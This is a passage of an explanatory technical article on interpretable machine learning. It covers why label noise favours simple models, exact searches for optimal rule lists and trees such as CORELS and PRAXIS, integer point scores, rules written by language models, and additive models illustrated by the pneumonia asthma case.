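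Such figures limit what the theory can guarantee. In one theorem, Semenova, Rudin and Parr assume that the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, 526 simple models are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best of them is nearly as accurate as the best complex model. If 0.1% are good, 5,156 are needed. If only $10^{-37}$ percent are good, no random sample of a feasible size would contain a good model. Simple classes are not random samples, so they can still contain accurate models, but the evidence that they do has to come from data.

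The results on the 38 datasets fit the theory. Wherever the ratio was large, five methods ranging from logistic regression to random forests performed within about five points of each other, and did about as well on new cases as on training cases. The methods sometimes also performed alike on datasets with a small ratio.

### How noise favours simple models

Good models seem especially numerous in lending, medicine and criminal justice. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to label noise, the randomness in an outcome that remains once all the recorded features are known. For example, two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one loses her job.

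Suppose model A is wrong on 5% of cases and model B on 10%, and then someone flips 20% of the outcomes at random. Model A now looks wrong if it made a mistake and the outcome stayed the same (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04), or if it was right and the outcome flipped (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19). Its observed error is 23%. In general, if $e$ is the original error and $\rho$ is the share of outcomes flipped:

$$e_{\text{observed}}=(1-2\rho)\,e+\rho$$

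| | Original outcomes | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Error of model A | 5% | 23% |
| Error of model B | 10% | 26% |
| Gap | 5 points | 3 points |
| Variance of model A's loss | 0.0475 | 0.177 |

With a margin of four points, model B is outside the Rashomon set before the noise is added and inside it afterwards. The last row shows the variance of the loss across cases, which is $e(1-e)$ because the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 test cases, the estimate of model A's error rate would have a standard error of 0.7 points on the original outcomes and 1.3 points on the noisy ones. Noise therefore narrows the gap between the models and makes each model's error rate harder to measure.

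Whether the lender should be satisfied with the three-point gap depends on where the noise comes from. If borrowers' lives are unpredictable, future outcomes will be just as random, and model B will make only three more mistakes per hundred applicants. If clerks recorded 20% of the outcomes wrongly, model B actually makes five more mistakes per hundred, but the gap looks like three because of the recording errors. Semenova and colleagues suspect that real datasets contain both kinds of noise. They cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels are noisy, but at least three of the five works they cite for that range concern image classification, where noise usually means a wrong label.

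From noise, Semenova and colleagues trace a path to simple models in four steps:

1. Noise raises the variance of the loss.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between error on training cases and error on new ones.
3. The developer notices this gap when testing on held-out cases, and restricts the search to simpler models.
4. In the simpler class a larger fraction of models is good, so an even simpler one may be among them.

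The table above shows the first step. For the second, Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap that includes the term $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal{R}|/p)/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among the good models, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of good models, $n$ is the number of training cases and $p$ is the allowed chance that the limit fails. When the variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.177, the term grows by a factor of 1.9. A higher limit doesn't prove that the gap grows, but the gap did grow when they added noise to four real datasets and trained trees of a fixed depth. Held-out testing also favoured shallower trees as noise increased.

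For the fourth step, Semenova and colleagues measured ratios on 19 datasets, using decision trees with one to seven levels and linear models with one to four features. The ratio fell as the models became more complex. They also proved that it falls for trees, assuming that every leaf of a good tree has a clear majority outcome and that some group of features is useless on its own. Under these assumptions, each extra level creates far more bad trees than good ones.

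In a separate experiment on 12 datasets, the researchers flipped up to 25% of the outcomes and recounted the good trees with an algorithm that lists all of them. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise.

The third step does the most to make simple models competitive, but it has two weaknesses. First, a simpler model may still be hard to read. When Semenova and colleagues added noise, held-out testing also led to boosted models with fewer trees, but a sum of fifty trees is about as opaque as a sum of a hundred. Second, more data weakens the effect. The term above contains $\sigma^2/n$, so a lender could offset the higher variance in the example by collecting 3.7 times as many cases.

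When Rudin began trying to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York in 2007, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The data came from dispatchers' notes and records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. Power engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem. Rudin says this made the predictions more accurate overall.

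### When simplicity costs accuracy

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats interpretability as a restriction to an unspecified subset of models. It splits a trained model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the class of allowed models, and estimation error, which is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data. Restricting the class can never reduce approximation error, but it may reduce estimation error, so total error can rise or fall.

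Suppose the best possible opaque model has an error of 20%, and limited data adds six points, for a total of 26%. The best possible readable model has an error of 22%, but the class of readable models is smaller, so limited data adds only two points, for a total of 24%. The error added by limited data, called estimation error, typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. With ten times as many cases, the totals would be about 21.9% for the opaque model and 22.6% for the readable one, so the opaque model would be more accurate. Whether a simple model is as accurate can therefore depend on the size of the dataset.

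Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why low-noise problems favour complex models. For a class of complexity $C$ and $m$ training cases, the usual bounds on the gap between training error and true error shrink like $\sqrt{C/m}$. When the error is close to zero, they can shrink like $C/m$. If $C/m$ is 0.01, the first bound is about 0.1 and the second about 0.01. A complex class that can fit the outcomes almost perfectly may benefit from the faster rate, while a simple class that can't remains at the slower one.

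Rudin accepts that low-noise problems, such as labeling a photograph of a chair, where the correct answer is always the same, are different from noisy ones. She agrees that complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing. Simple models also work poorly when their inputs are individual pixels.

Noise helps simple models most when there are too few data to reveal a complex pattern, or when the predictable part of the outcome is simple. In language, the next word is often unpredictable, but large neural networks still predict it far better than any simple model because they learn from enormous amounts of text and the regularities in language are intricate.

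Some low-noise problems are easy for every kind of model. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues cite MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well because the classes are far apart. They also describe the opposite case, where a complicated function determines every outcome exactly and the Rashomon set can be tiny. Imitating an opaque model poses this problem, because the model's outputs contain no noise.

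A 2011 comparison by Johansson and colleagues did find that a transparent method was less accurate on tabular data. Across 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks, random forests beat the main transparent method by an average of just under five percentage points, according to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025). That gap may be acceptable for some purposes, and newer methods might narrow it.

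A simple model may also exist but be very hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for several yes-or-no conditions joined by "and". Even if such a rule fits the data perfectly, no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in reasonable time, and most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists. A computer can quickly find an equivalent formula built from clauses of three conditions each, but with 23 yes-or-no features there are 97,336 possible clauses, and the result may be unreadable. This is a worst case, and Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report finding a seven-leaf tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds, with an accuracy of about 72%.

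### Equally good models that disagree

The conditions that favour simple models can also make individual decisions arbitrary. If two loan models are each wrong about 270 of the same 1,000 applicants and share 200 of those mistakes, each has 70 mistakes of its own, and they disagree about 140 people. Overall accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer either model, but the choice determines whether each of those 140 applicants gets a loan.

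Semenova and colleagues measure this with pattern diversity, the average share of cases on which two different sets of predictions from good models disagree. They prove that it cannot exceed $2(e+\theta)(1-e-\theta)+2\theta$, where $e$ is the lowest error in the class and $\theta$ is the margin. With a margin of two points, the limit is 17% if the best model's error is 5%, and 45% if it is 27%, as in the loan data. Actual disagreement may be much lower. When they added noise to real datasets, diversity rose for most but stayed about the same for the FICO data, which were probably noisy already.

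Good models can also rely on different features. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues tested this on the FICO data by shuffling one feature at a time among the applicants and recording how much the model's loss rose:

| Model | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 1% | 12% |
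| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The support vector machine is an opaque method that draws a curved boundary between the two outcomes. The last row is the readable model that Chen and colleagues built. That model and logistic regression are almost equally accurate, but shuffling the share of revolving credit in use raises the loss of logistic regression by 23% and makes no difference to the readable model. This may be partly because the external risk estimate overlaps with other features, so a model can get similar information from different columns.

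This limits what a reader can learn from an interpretable model. If the lender tells an applicant that recent credit inquiries led to her refusal, that can be true of the lender's model, but it doesn't show that inquiries cause default or that a different, equally accurate model would have refused her. Breiman's warning about treating one model as a description of nature applies to interpretable models too, perhaps more so, because people are more likely to draw conclusions from a model they can read.

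Opaque models are no better in this respect. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues, who found that changing only the random starting point of training can greatly alter how a model behaves. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues see the abundance of good models mainly as an opportunity, since a lender can choose one that also respects monotonicity or treats groups more equally. With an algorithm that lists all the good models in a class, the lender could also look up the highest and lowest risk those models predict for an applicant, and send the case to a loan officer if the two are far apart.

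### What to check before building

A developer can first ask whether the recorded features determine the outcome. Reoffending, loan default and hospital readmission all depend on events that nobody has recorded yet, so some noise is certain. Pairs of past cases with nearly identical features but different outcomes are direct evidence of noise. If clerical error is a likely cause, the developer can check a sample of the outcomes by hand to judge how far to trust a small difference in accuracy between models.

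The most informative test is to compare several standard methods of different kinds, at least one of them simple, on the same held-out cases. Semenova, Rudin and Parr recommend this because it takes much less computing than searching for the best interpretable model. Similar accuracy across the methods, with little difference between training and held-out error, suggests a large Rashomon set. It isn't proof, partly because the methods may have found nearly the same model. Counting the cases where their predictions differ will show whether they did.

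The developer can also train trees of increasing depth. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found the same general pattern in all 38 datasets. Training error fell as the trees deepened and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio dropped. If held-out error stops improving after three or four levels, a readable tree may be enough. If it is still falling at depth ten, a short list of rules probably can't capture the relationship, though an additive model still may.

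Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis suggests repeating the comparison with a quarter, half and all of the data. If the opaque model's lead grows with each increase, it will probably keep growing as more records arrive, and a simple model that matches it today may fall behind.

A poor result from an old method is weak evidence that no good simple model exists. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different samples of the data. They advise developers to record the accuracy of opaque models first, then try to match it with interpretable methods from the 2020s.

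## Building rule lists, decision trees and point scores

CART grows a tree from the top down. It picks the question that best separates the outcomes, splits the cases by answer, and repeats this on each side, without going back to change earlier questions. This kind of procedure, called greedy, is fast, but the question that looks best at the start may not belong in the best tree.

Suppose half of all borrowers meet condition A, half independently meet condition B, and a borrower defaults if exactly one of the two holds. Neither condition predicts default on its own, so CART starts with any third feature that looks slightly informative. Even if it then splits on A and B in both branches, it needs eight leaves (end points that give a prediction) to classify every borrower correctly, although four would be enough. For Monk 2, a standard test dataset, Rudin and colleagues show a CART tree with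 16 leaves and an optimised tree with nine.

A greedy method such as CART also doesn't show how much better another model could be, so a poor result from it is weak evidence that small models in general perform poorly.

### Scoring the whole model

The alternative is to give every possible model a score and search for the lowest:

$$R(f)=\frac{\text{misclassified training cases}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

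This is the training formula from earlier with the constant written as $\lambda$. The size is the number of rules in a list, leaving out the final "otherwise", or the number of leaves in a tree. With 1,000 cases and a penalty of 0.01:

| Rule list | Errors | Error rate | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rules | 330 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 8 rules | 310 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The shorter list scores better. At this penalty, an extra rule lowers the score only if it prevents more than ten errors, and the five extra rules prevent only 20 in total. The two lists would tie at a penalty of 0.004, and the longer one would score better at any lower penalty.

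### How bounds shrink the search

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a program that finds the rule list with the lowest score and proves that no other list has a lower one. The main experiment used about 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". These can form 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five.

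CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and keeps the best complete list found so far. The first matching rule decides a case, so later rules can't correct earlier rules' mistakes. Any extension of a list therefore scores at least the error plus the penalty from the rules already in it. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.36, and a two-rule beginning already misclassifies 345 of the 1,000 cases. Every list that starts this way scores at least 0.345 + 0.02 = 0.365, so CORELS discards them all. With 122 conditions, that one comparison removes about 1.7 million lists of up to five rules.

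Other bounds remove more candidates:

- A list of 36 rules has a penalty of 0.36 before it makes any mistakes, so the search can ignore lists that long.
- Each rule in the best list must apply to at least ten of the 1,000 cases and get at least ten right. Otherwise a shorter list would score better.
- Two beginnings with the same conditions in a different order cover the same cases, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate one.
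- If twelve people have identical features and five of them reoffended, every list makes at least five mistakes on that group.

CORELS spends most of its running time proving that its rule list is the best one. On data about police stops in New York, with 46 conditions and a penalty of 0.01, it found the best list in under a hundredth of a second and took 70 seconds to rule out the rest. With a penalty of 0.0025, the whole run took about 27 minutes, because a lower penalty allows longer lists and weakens the bounds.

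A proof that a rule list is optimal covers only the training cases and the conditions the developer supplied, so the list can still do badly on new cases.

### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It draws on more than 130 questions. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published the scores and criminal records of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014. Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 complete records to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. They tested CORELS with the ten-part method described earlier for the FICO data. In seven of the ten runs it produced essentially this list:

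1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10. Following ProPublica, the researchers counted 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

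| Model | Correct on test cases | Error rate | Standard deviation across the ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS | 66.5% | 33.5% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 34.0% | 1.9 points |

The gap is three or four people in each test of about 690, well within the variation between tests. Neither model is very accurate, since predicting "no" for everyone would be wrong 46% of the time. A list using only age and prior offences did about as well.

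Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if it weren't secret. The comparison with COMPAS is therefore more relevant to secrecy than to complexity. Better evidence about complexity is that random forests, support vector machines and a boosting method did not differ significantly in accuracy from CORELS on the same records. CART did not differ significantly either, so on these data the exact search produced a short list and a proof of optimality, but no gain in accuracy.

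Both models wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones, and more often failed to flag white defendants who went on to reoffend. CORELS never used race, even when it was available. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history explain the gap, since Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. They say that people can debate their list's fairness more easily, but do not claim that the list is fair.

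The COMPAS data have serious faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. This kept too many reoffenders in the data and inflated the reoffending rate. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises further objections by Bao and colleagues: the recorded outcome is a biased measure of reoffending, there is no reliable ground truth to correct it against, and the records of race contain errors. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) relays advice against using the data to demonstrate new fairness methods.

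These faults probably favour CORELS, because it learned from the same flawed records that the researchers used for testing, while the designers of COMPAS presumably did not fit it to them. The comparison shows only that the secret score had no visible advantage over three rules on these records.

### Optimal trees

Trees are harder to optimise than lists because both answers to a question can lead to further questions. With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth 4, according to a count cited in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026).

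*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, which combines bounds like those in CORELS with stored solutions. The best way to finish a tree for a group of cases depends only on which cases it contains. Asking "under 25?" and then "male?" isolates the same young men as asking in the reverse order, so GOSDT solves that group once and reuses the answer.

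Numerical features add many possible questions, because a cut-off could fall between any two recorded values. Some earlier programs saved time by ignoring cut-offs between neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues proved that this shortcut can reduce accuracy. In an example they constructed, the best tree was right on 93.5% of the training cases, compared with 92.2% for the best tree found under the shortcut.

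Later methods gave up some certainty for speed. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) first trains an opaque set of boosted trees and uses it to guess, for example, which cut-offs matter. On the COMPAS and FICO data, the resulting trees did about as well on test cases as those from a commercial optimiser, whose larger trees did better only on the training cases.

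In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) build trees by searching thoroughly near the top and greedily near the leaves. Each extra level multiplies the number of possible trees, so using a greedy method for the lowest levels avoids most of the computation. They report that this is orders of magnitude faster, with negligible loss in performance.

### Point scores

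A point score, or score card, is a weighted sum with small whole-number weights. Doctors and criminologists have long written such cards by hand. Rudin prints one that a computer derived from data, which estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest for a local ordinance offence | 1 |
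| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for a local ordinance offence, gets one point for the arrests and one for age. A total of 2 means a 73.1% risk of arrest. The risk is $1/(1+e^{-(s-1)})$, where $s$ is the total, so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

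Making a card by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights often harms accuracy. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.3 round to 0, 0 and 1, which removes two features. RiskSLIM, the method behind this card, instead searches directly for whole-number weights from −10 to 10 that minimise the logistic loss plus a penalty for each non-zero weight. Twenty features allow about 3 × 10²⁶ such cards, yet Rudin reports that RiskSLIM can find the best or nearly the best card in minutes for a moderate number of features, whereas one of her medical collaborators had spent months trying to build a card by hand.

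*FasterRisk* (2022) describes a faster method. It starts from a pool of good solutions with decimal weights, and multiplies the weights by various constants before rounding them one at a time. Multiplied by 2.5, the weights above become 1, 1 and 3.25, which round to 1, 1 and 3, so all three features keep nonzero weights. The total score is divided by 2.5 before it is converted to a risk. FasterRisk produces a collection of cards within minutes, and an expert can choose among them.

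### Listing all the good trees

Many datasets allow many good trees, and the one with the lowest score may have a flaw that only an expert would notice. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues say that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they see, because they can see what is wrong with it. If a program returns only one tree, the developer has to turn each objection into a new constraint and run the search again. A program that returns all the good trees avoids these repeated searches.

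TreeFARMS was the first program to list every tree whose score is close to the best, but it often runs out of memory. PRAXIS, which Heile and colleagues published in June 2026, approximates the same list by giving each part of the tree an error budget:

1. Set a total budget. With 1,000 cases and a penalty equal to ten errors per leaf, a good tree might cost 300. A tolerance of 3% gives a budget of 309.
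2. For each possible first question, divide the cases and use a quick method to build a good tree on each side. If the two trees cost 150 and 165, the total of 315 is over budget, so PRAXIS drops the question.
3. If they cost 140 and 160, keep the question. The left side can then cost up to 309 − 160 = 149, and the right side up to 309 − 140 = 169.
4. Repeat this on each side with its own budget. If a cheaper tree turns up on one side, raise the budget for the other.

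Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the budget. It can miss a good tree if the quick method overestimates the cost of one side. Heile and colleagues checked this on 22 datasets for which exact methods could produce the full list. PRAXIS found at least 98% of the good trees on average for every dataset, and all of them for most. They also compared running times for trees of depth up to 5, with a penalty of 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%:

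| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | SORTeD (exact) | TreeFARMS (exact) | RESPLIT (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s | 7 s | 65 s | 12 s |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 s | 18 h | did not finish | 39 min |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s | 34 h | did not finish | 43 min |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | 50 min | did not finish | did not finish | 37 h |
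| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min | did not finish | did not finish | did not finish |

"Did not finish" means the program needed more than 90 hours or more than 200 gigabytes of memory. For the last two datasets, nobody knows the full list or what share of it PRAXIS found.

PRAXIS can also find a single tree quickly. With a tolerance of 3%, its best tree scored the same as the provably optimal tree on every dataset where an exact solver finished.

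A program can check each tree in the list and drop any that break a requirement. A lender might remove trees in which more missed payments lower the predicted risk, remove those that use a feature its officers can't verify, and then rank the rest by the difference in error rates between groups. When a requirement is hard to write down, an expert can browse the trees instead. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues demonstrate TimberTrek, an interactive display, on the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data.

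### Rules written by language models

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, October 2026) tested whether language models that write code could write the rules instead. It first compared twelve interpretable methods on eight tabular datasets. The best rule learner was SLIPPER, a greedy method from 1999. CORELS came second, so a rule list that is provably the best of its kind can lose to a more flexible kind of model.

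SLIPPER gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of all the rules that match a case. If a case matches two rules with weights 0.7 and 0.4, and the default weight is −0.8, the total is 0.3. Because the total is positive, the model predicts the outcome. Adding weights takes more work to follow than a list in which the first matching rule decides the prediction.

Kumar and colleagues kept SLIPPER's procedure but replaced its search for rules with a language model, and called the result CLIPPER:

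1. Draw up to 100 training cases, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly.
2. Show them to the language model and ask for one rule, written as a short program.
3. Test the rule on all the training cases, and keep it if it separates the outcomes well enough.
4. Change the importance of each case and repeat.

The finished rules run without a language model. The table gives the average test error on seven tabular datasets, including COMPAS. In these tests, CLIPPER used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, which could also check how many training cases a proposed rule covered.

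| Training cases | CLIPPER | SLIPPER |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| 600 | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| 2,000 | 22.2% | 21.3% |

The language model helped most when data were scarce. In another version, its prompt also included the best single condition for each feature, found by SLIPPER's search. This version beat SLIPPER at every data size tested except 2,000 cases, and it beat CORELS and RIPPER, another established rule learner, at all five sizes.

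The advantage seems to come partly from subject knowledge in the language model. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features and categories with meaningless codes, the error with 250 cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8% across all eight datasets. These are well-known public datasets, so the model may also have memorized something about them during training.

CLIPPER did much better on text, where rules can use patterns of words. With 750 training texts, its average error on five spam and sentiment datasets was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER using the same kind of word tests. It also beat RuleChef, another system in which a language model writes rules, in all 50 comparisons on sorting bank customers' questions. CLIPPER also had the lowest error on a text dataset whose labels appeared after the language model's training ended, so memorized data can't fully explain these results.

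The rule sets were short, with medians between 4.5 and 13.5 rules depending on the settings, but Kumar and colleagues did not test whether people could follow them. CLIPPER also does not prove that its rule set is the best possible, and running it again on the same data can produce different rules.

### How these models go wrong

Cut-offs turn gradual effects into jumps. On the score card above, a person with three prior arrests and no ordinance offence has a risk of 73.1% if released at 24 and 50.0% if released at 25. The risk then stays the same until 40, when it falls to 26.9%. People's behaviour does not change that abruptly with age. More cut-offs would make the jumps smaller but the card longer. An additive model can use a curve instead.

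The chosen rules can also change with small changes in the data. In three of the ten COMPAS runs, CORELS added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, so the prediction for a 24-year-old with two priors depended on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside. Angelino and colleagues found that the rules varied more with smaller penalties. Trees can change even more, because a different first question changes every group below it. If the best trees for two first questions score 0.300 and 0.301 on 1,000 cases, correcting a couple of records could reverse their order.

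A readable rule can still rely on a feature that means little. One of the CORELS lists for New York predicts that police will find a weapon on anyone they search at a location recorded as "transit authority". This may reflect how police chose whom to search there, and the location is not evidence about the person. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models only predict and are unsuitable for making policy, partly because they are not causal. The "local ordinance" item on the score card raises a similar doubt, since ordinances and their enforcement differ between towns.

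Developers can also overestimate a model's accuracy if they try several penalties and keep the one with the lowest test error, because the test cases then become part of the training. With 692 test cases and an accuracy near 66.5%, the standard error is about 1.8 points. If five penalties gave equally good models with independent results, the best of the five would look about two points better than it really is, on average. The bias is smaller when the models share most of their mistakes, but it can still exceed the half-point gap between CORELS and COMPAS. Developers can avoid it by splitting the training cases again to choose the penalty, and using the test cases only once. The same applies to choosing one tree from a thousand good ones.

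## Building additive models and checking the patterns they learn

An additive model gives each feature a curve, which can make the score card's sudden jumps much smaller. To get a prediction, a reader looks up the height of every curve at the person's values and adds the heights together:

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

Here $r$ is the predicted probability, $x_j$ is the person's value on feature $j$, and $f_j$ is that feature's curve. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds $r/(1-r)$. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the same starting point for everyone. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

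Suppose a lender's additive model has an intercept of −2.0, and an applicant is using most of her available credit, missed a payment last month and has a long credit history. A log-odds total of $s$ means a risk of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so with made-up curve heights her prediction adds up as follows:

| Term | Height | Running total | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Share of credit in use | +0.8 | −1.2 | 23% |
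| Missed payment | +0.5 | −0.7 | 33% |
| Length of history | −0.4 | −1.1 | 25% |

Without the last term, her risk would be 33%, so her long history lowers it by eight percentage points. The same −0.4 would make less difference to a safer applicant whose total was −3.0 before that term, lowering the risk from 4.7% to 3.2%.

Some effects depend on two features together, so a richer version of the model adds terms for a short list $S$ of feature pairs:

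$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}=\beta_0+\sum_{j}f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)\in S}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

A reader can view each pair term as a heat map. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) shows one for age and cancer in a model of death from pneumonia. Among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk, while among those without it risk rises with age, a difference that separate curves for age and cancer could not represent.

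### Fitting the curves one feature at a time

Statisticians traditionally fitted additive models with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software, builds the curves from many small decision trees instead. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, set out the procedure:

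1. Sort the values of each numerical feature into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. Start with every curve flat at zero.
2. Calculate the current error for each case, which is the outcome minus the prediction.
3. Fit a small tree, with perhaps three leaves, that predicts this error from the first feature alone.
4. Multiply the tree's outputs by a small number such as 0.01 and add them to that feature's curve.
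5. Recalculate the errors and do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first, and repeat for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

For example, if the model currently predicts 12% for everyone and 30% of borrowers with short histories defaulted, the average error for that group is 0.18. This round raises that part of the curve by 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018.

Each tree uses only one feature, so all the trees for that feature add up to a single curve, stored as a table with one number per bin. Ordinary boosted trees can't be separated this way because a single tree can split on several features. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that an additive model of this kind is equivalent to a decision tree with at most one level per feature. The additive form is more compact, since ten curves of ten bins each contain 100 numbers, while the equivalent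 tree could have ten billion leaves.

When features overlap, the tiny steps ensure that the order of the features has little effect on the result. Suppose two columns are exact copies, and a numerical outcome differs by 1 between their high and low values. If each step fit the whole remaining difference, the first column's curve would account for all of it and the second would stay flat. If each step fits only 1% of the remaining difference, the first curve gains 0.01, the second gains 0.0099, and they continue in turn until they reach about 0.5025 and 0.4975.

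To add pair terms, the software first fits the single-feature curves, then ranks all pairs of features by how well they predict the remaining errors. In the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues kept 10 of 1,035 pairs. Fitting is slower than with comparable methods, but prediction is very fast because it takes only lookups and additions.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared fitting methods on ten datasets. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it. Random guessing scores 50%. The explainable boosting machine, without pair terms, averaged 86.6%, the same as boosted trees that could combine up to three features. Random forests averaged 85.5% and logistic regression 85.3%. The boosting machine did worse than other methods on some datasets, such as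 one set of intensive-care records, where it scored 83.4% and random forests scored 86.0%.

### The asthma pattern

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a healthcare project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for people who are not very ill. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 86% on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

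The researchers also trained a system that learned readable rules, and one rule lowered the predicted risk for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma, the opposite of what doctors would expect. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent these patients directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

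A low test error does not rule out this kind of flaw. The held-out patients received the same care as the training patients, so a model that predicts a low risk for asthma patients does better on the test.

The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. They could repair this, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they had found the pattern only because they could read the rules, and they could not know what else needed fixing. Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would notice. The researchers therefore chose readable models such as logistic regression over the networks. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

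Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem two decades later with 14,199 of the project's patients and 46 features. They also tried to predict which patients of a large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days. The table shows the AUC on held-out patients:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.3% | 75.2% |
| Random forest | 84.6% | 76.7% |
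| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 84.9% | 78.4% |
| Additive model | 85.4% | 78.0% |
| Additive model with pair terms | 85.8% | 78.3% |

The additive models were at least as accurate as the opaque ones on pneumonia and close to the best on readmission. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a plot that anyone could check.

### Reading, questioning and editing the curves

Caruana and colleagues recommend showing experts each curve next to a histogram of how many patients have each value. They also add error bars, found by refitting the model on 100 random resamples of the data and measuring how much the curve moves. If there are fewer than about 50 curves, experts can see them in the order they are used to. With more, it helps to put the most influential first.

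The expert then looks for directions, jumps and flat stretches that seem wrong. The pneumonia curves raised several questions:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Asthma lowers risk | Patients went straight to intensive care |
| Chronic lung disease and past chest pain lower risk | Possibly earlier or more intensive care |
| Risk jumps at age 67 | Possibly retirement and changes in health insurance |
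| Risk falls after age 100 | Very few patients are that old |
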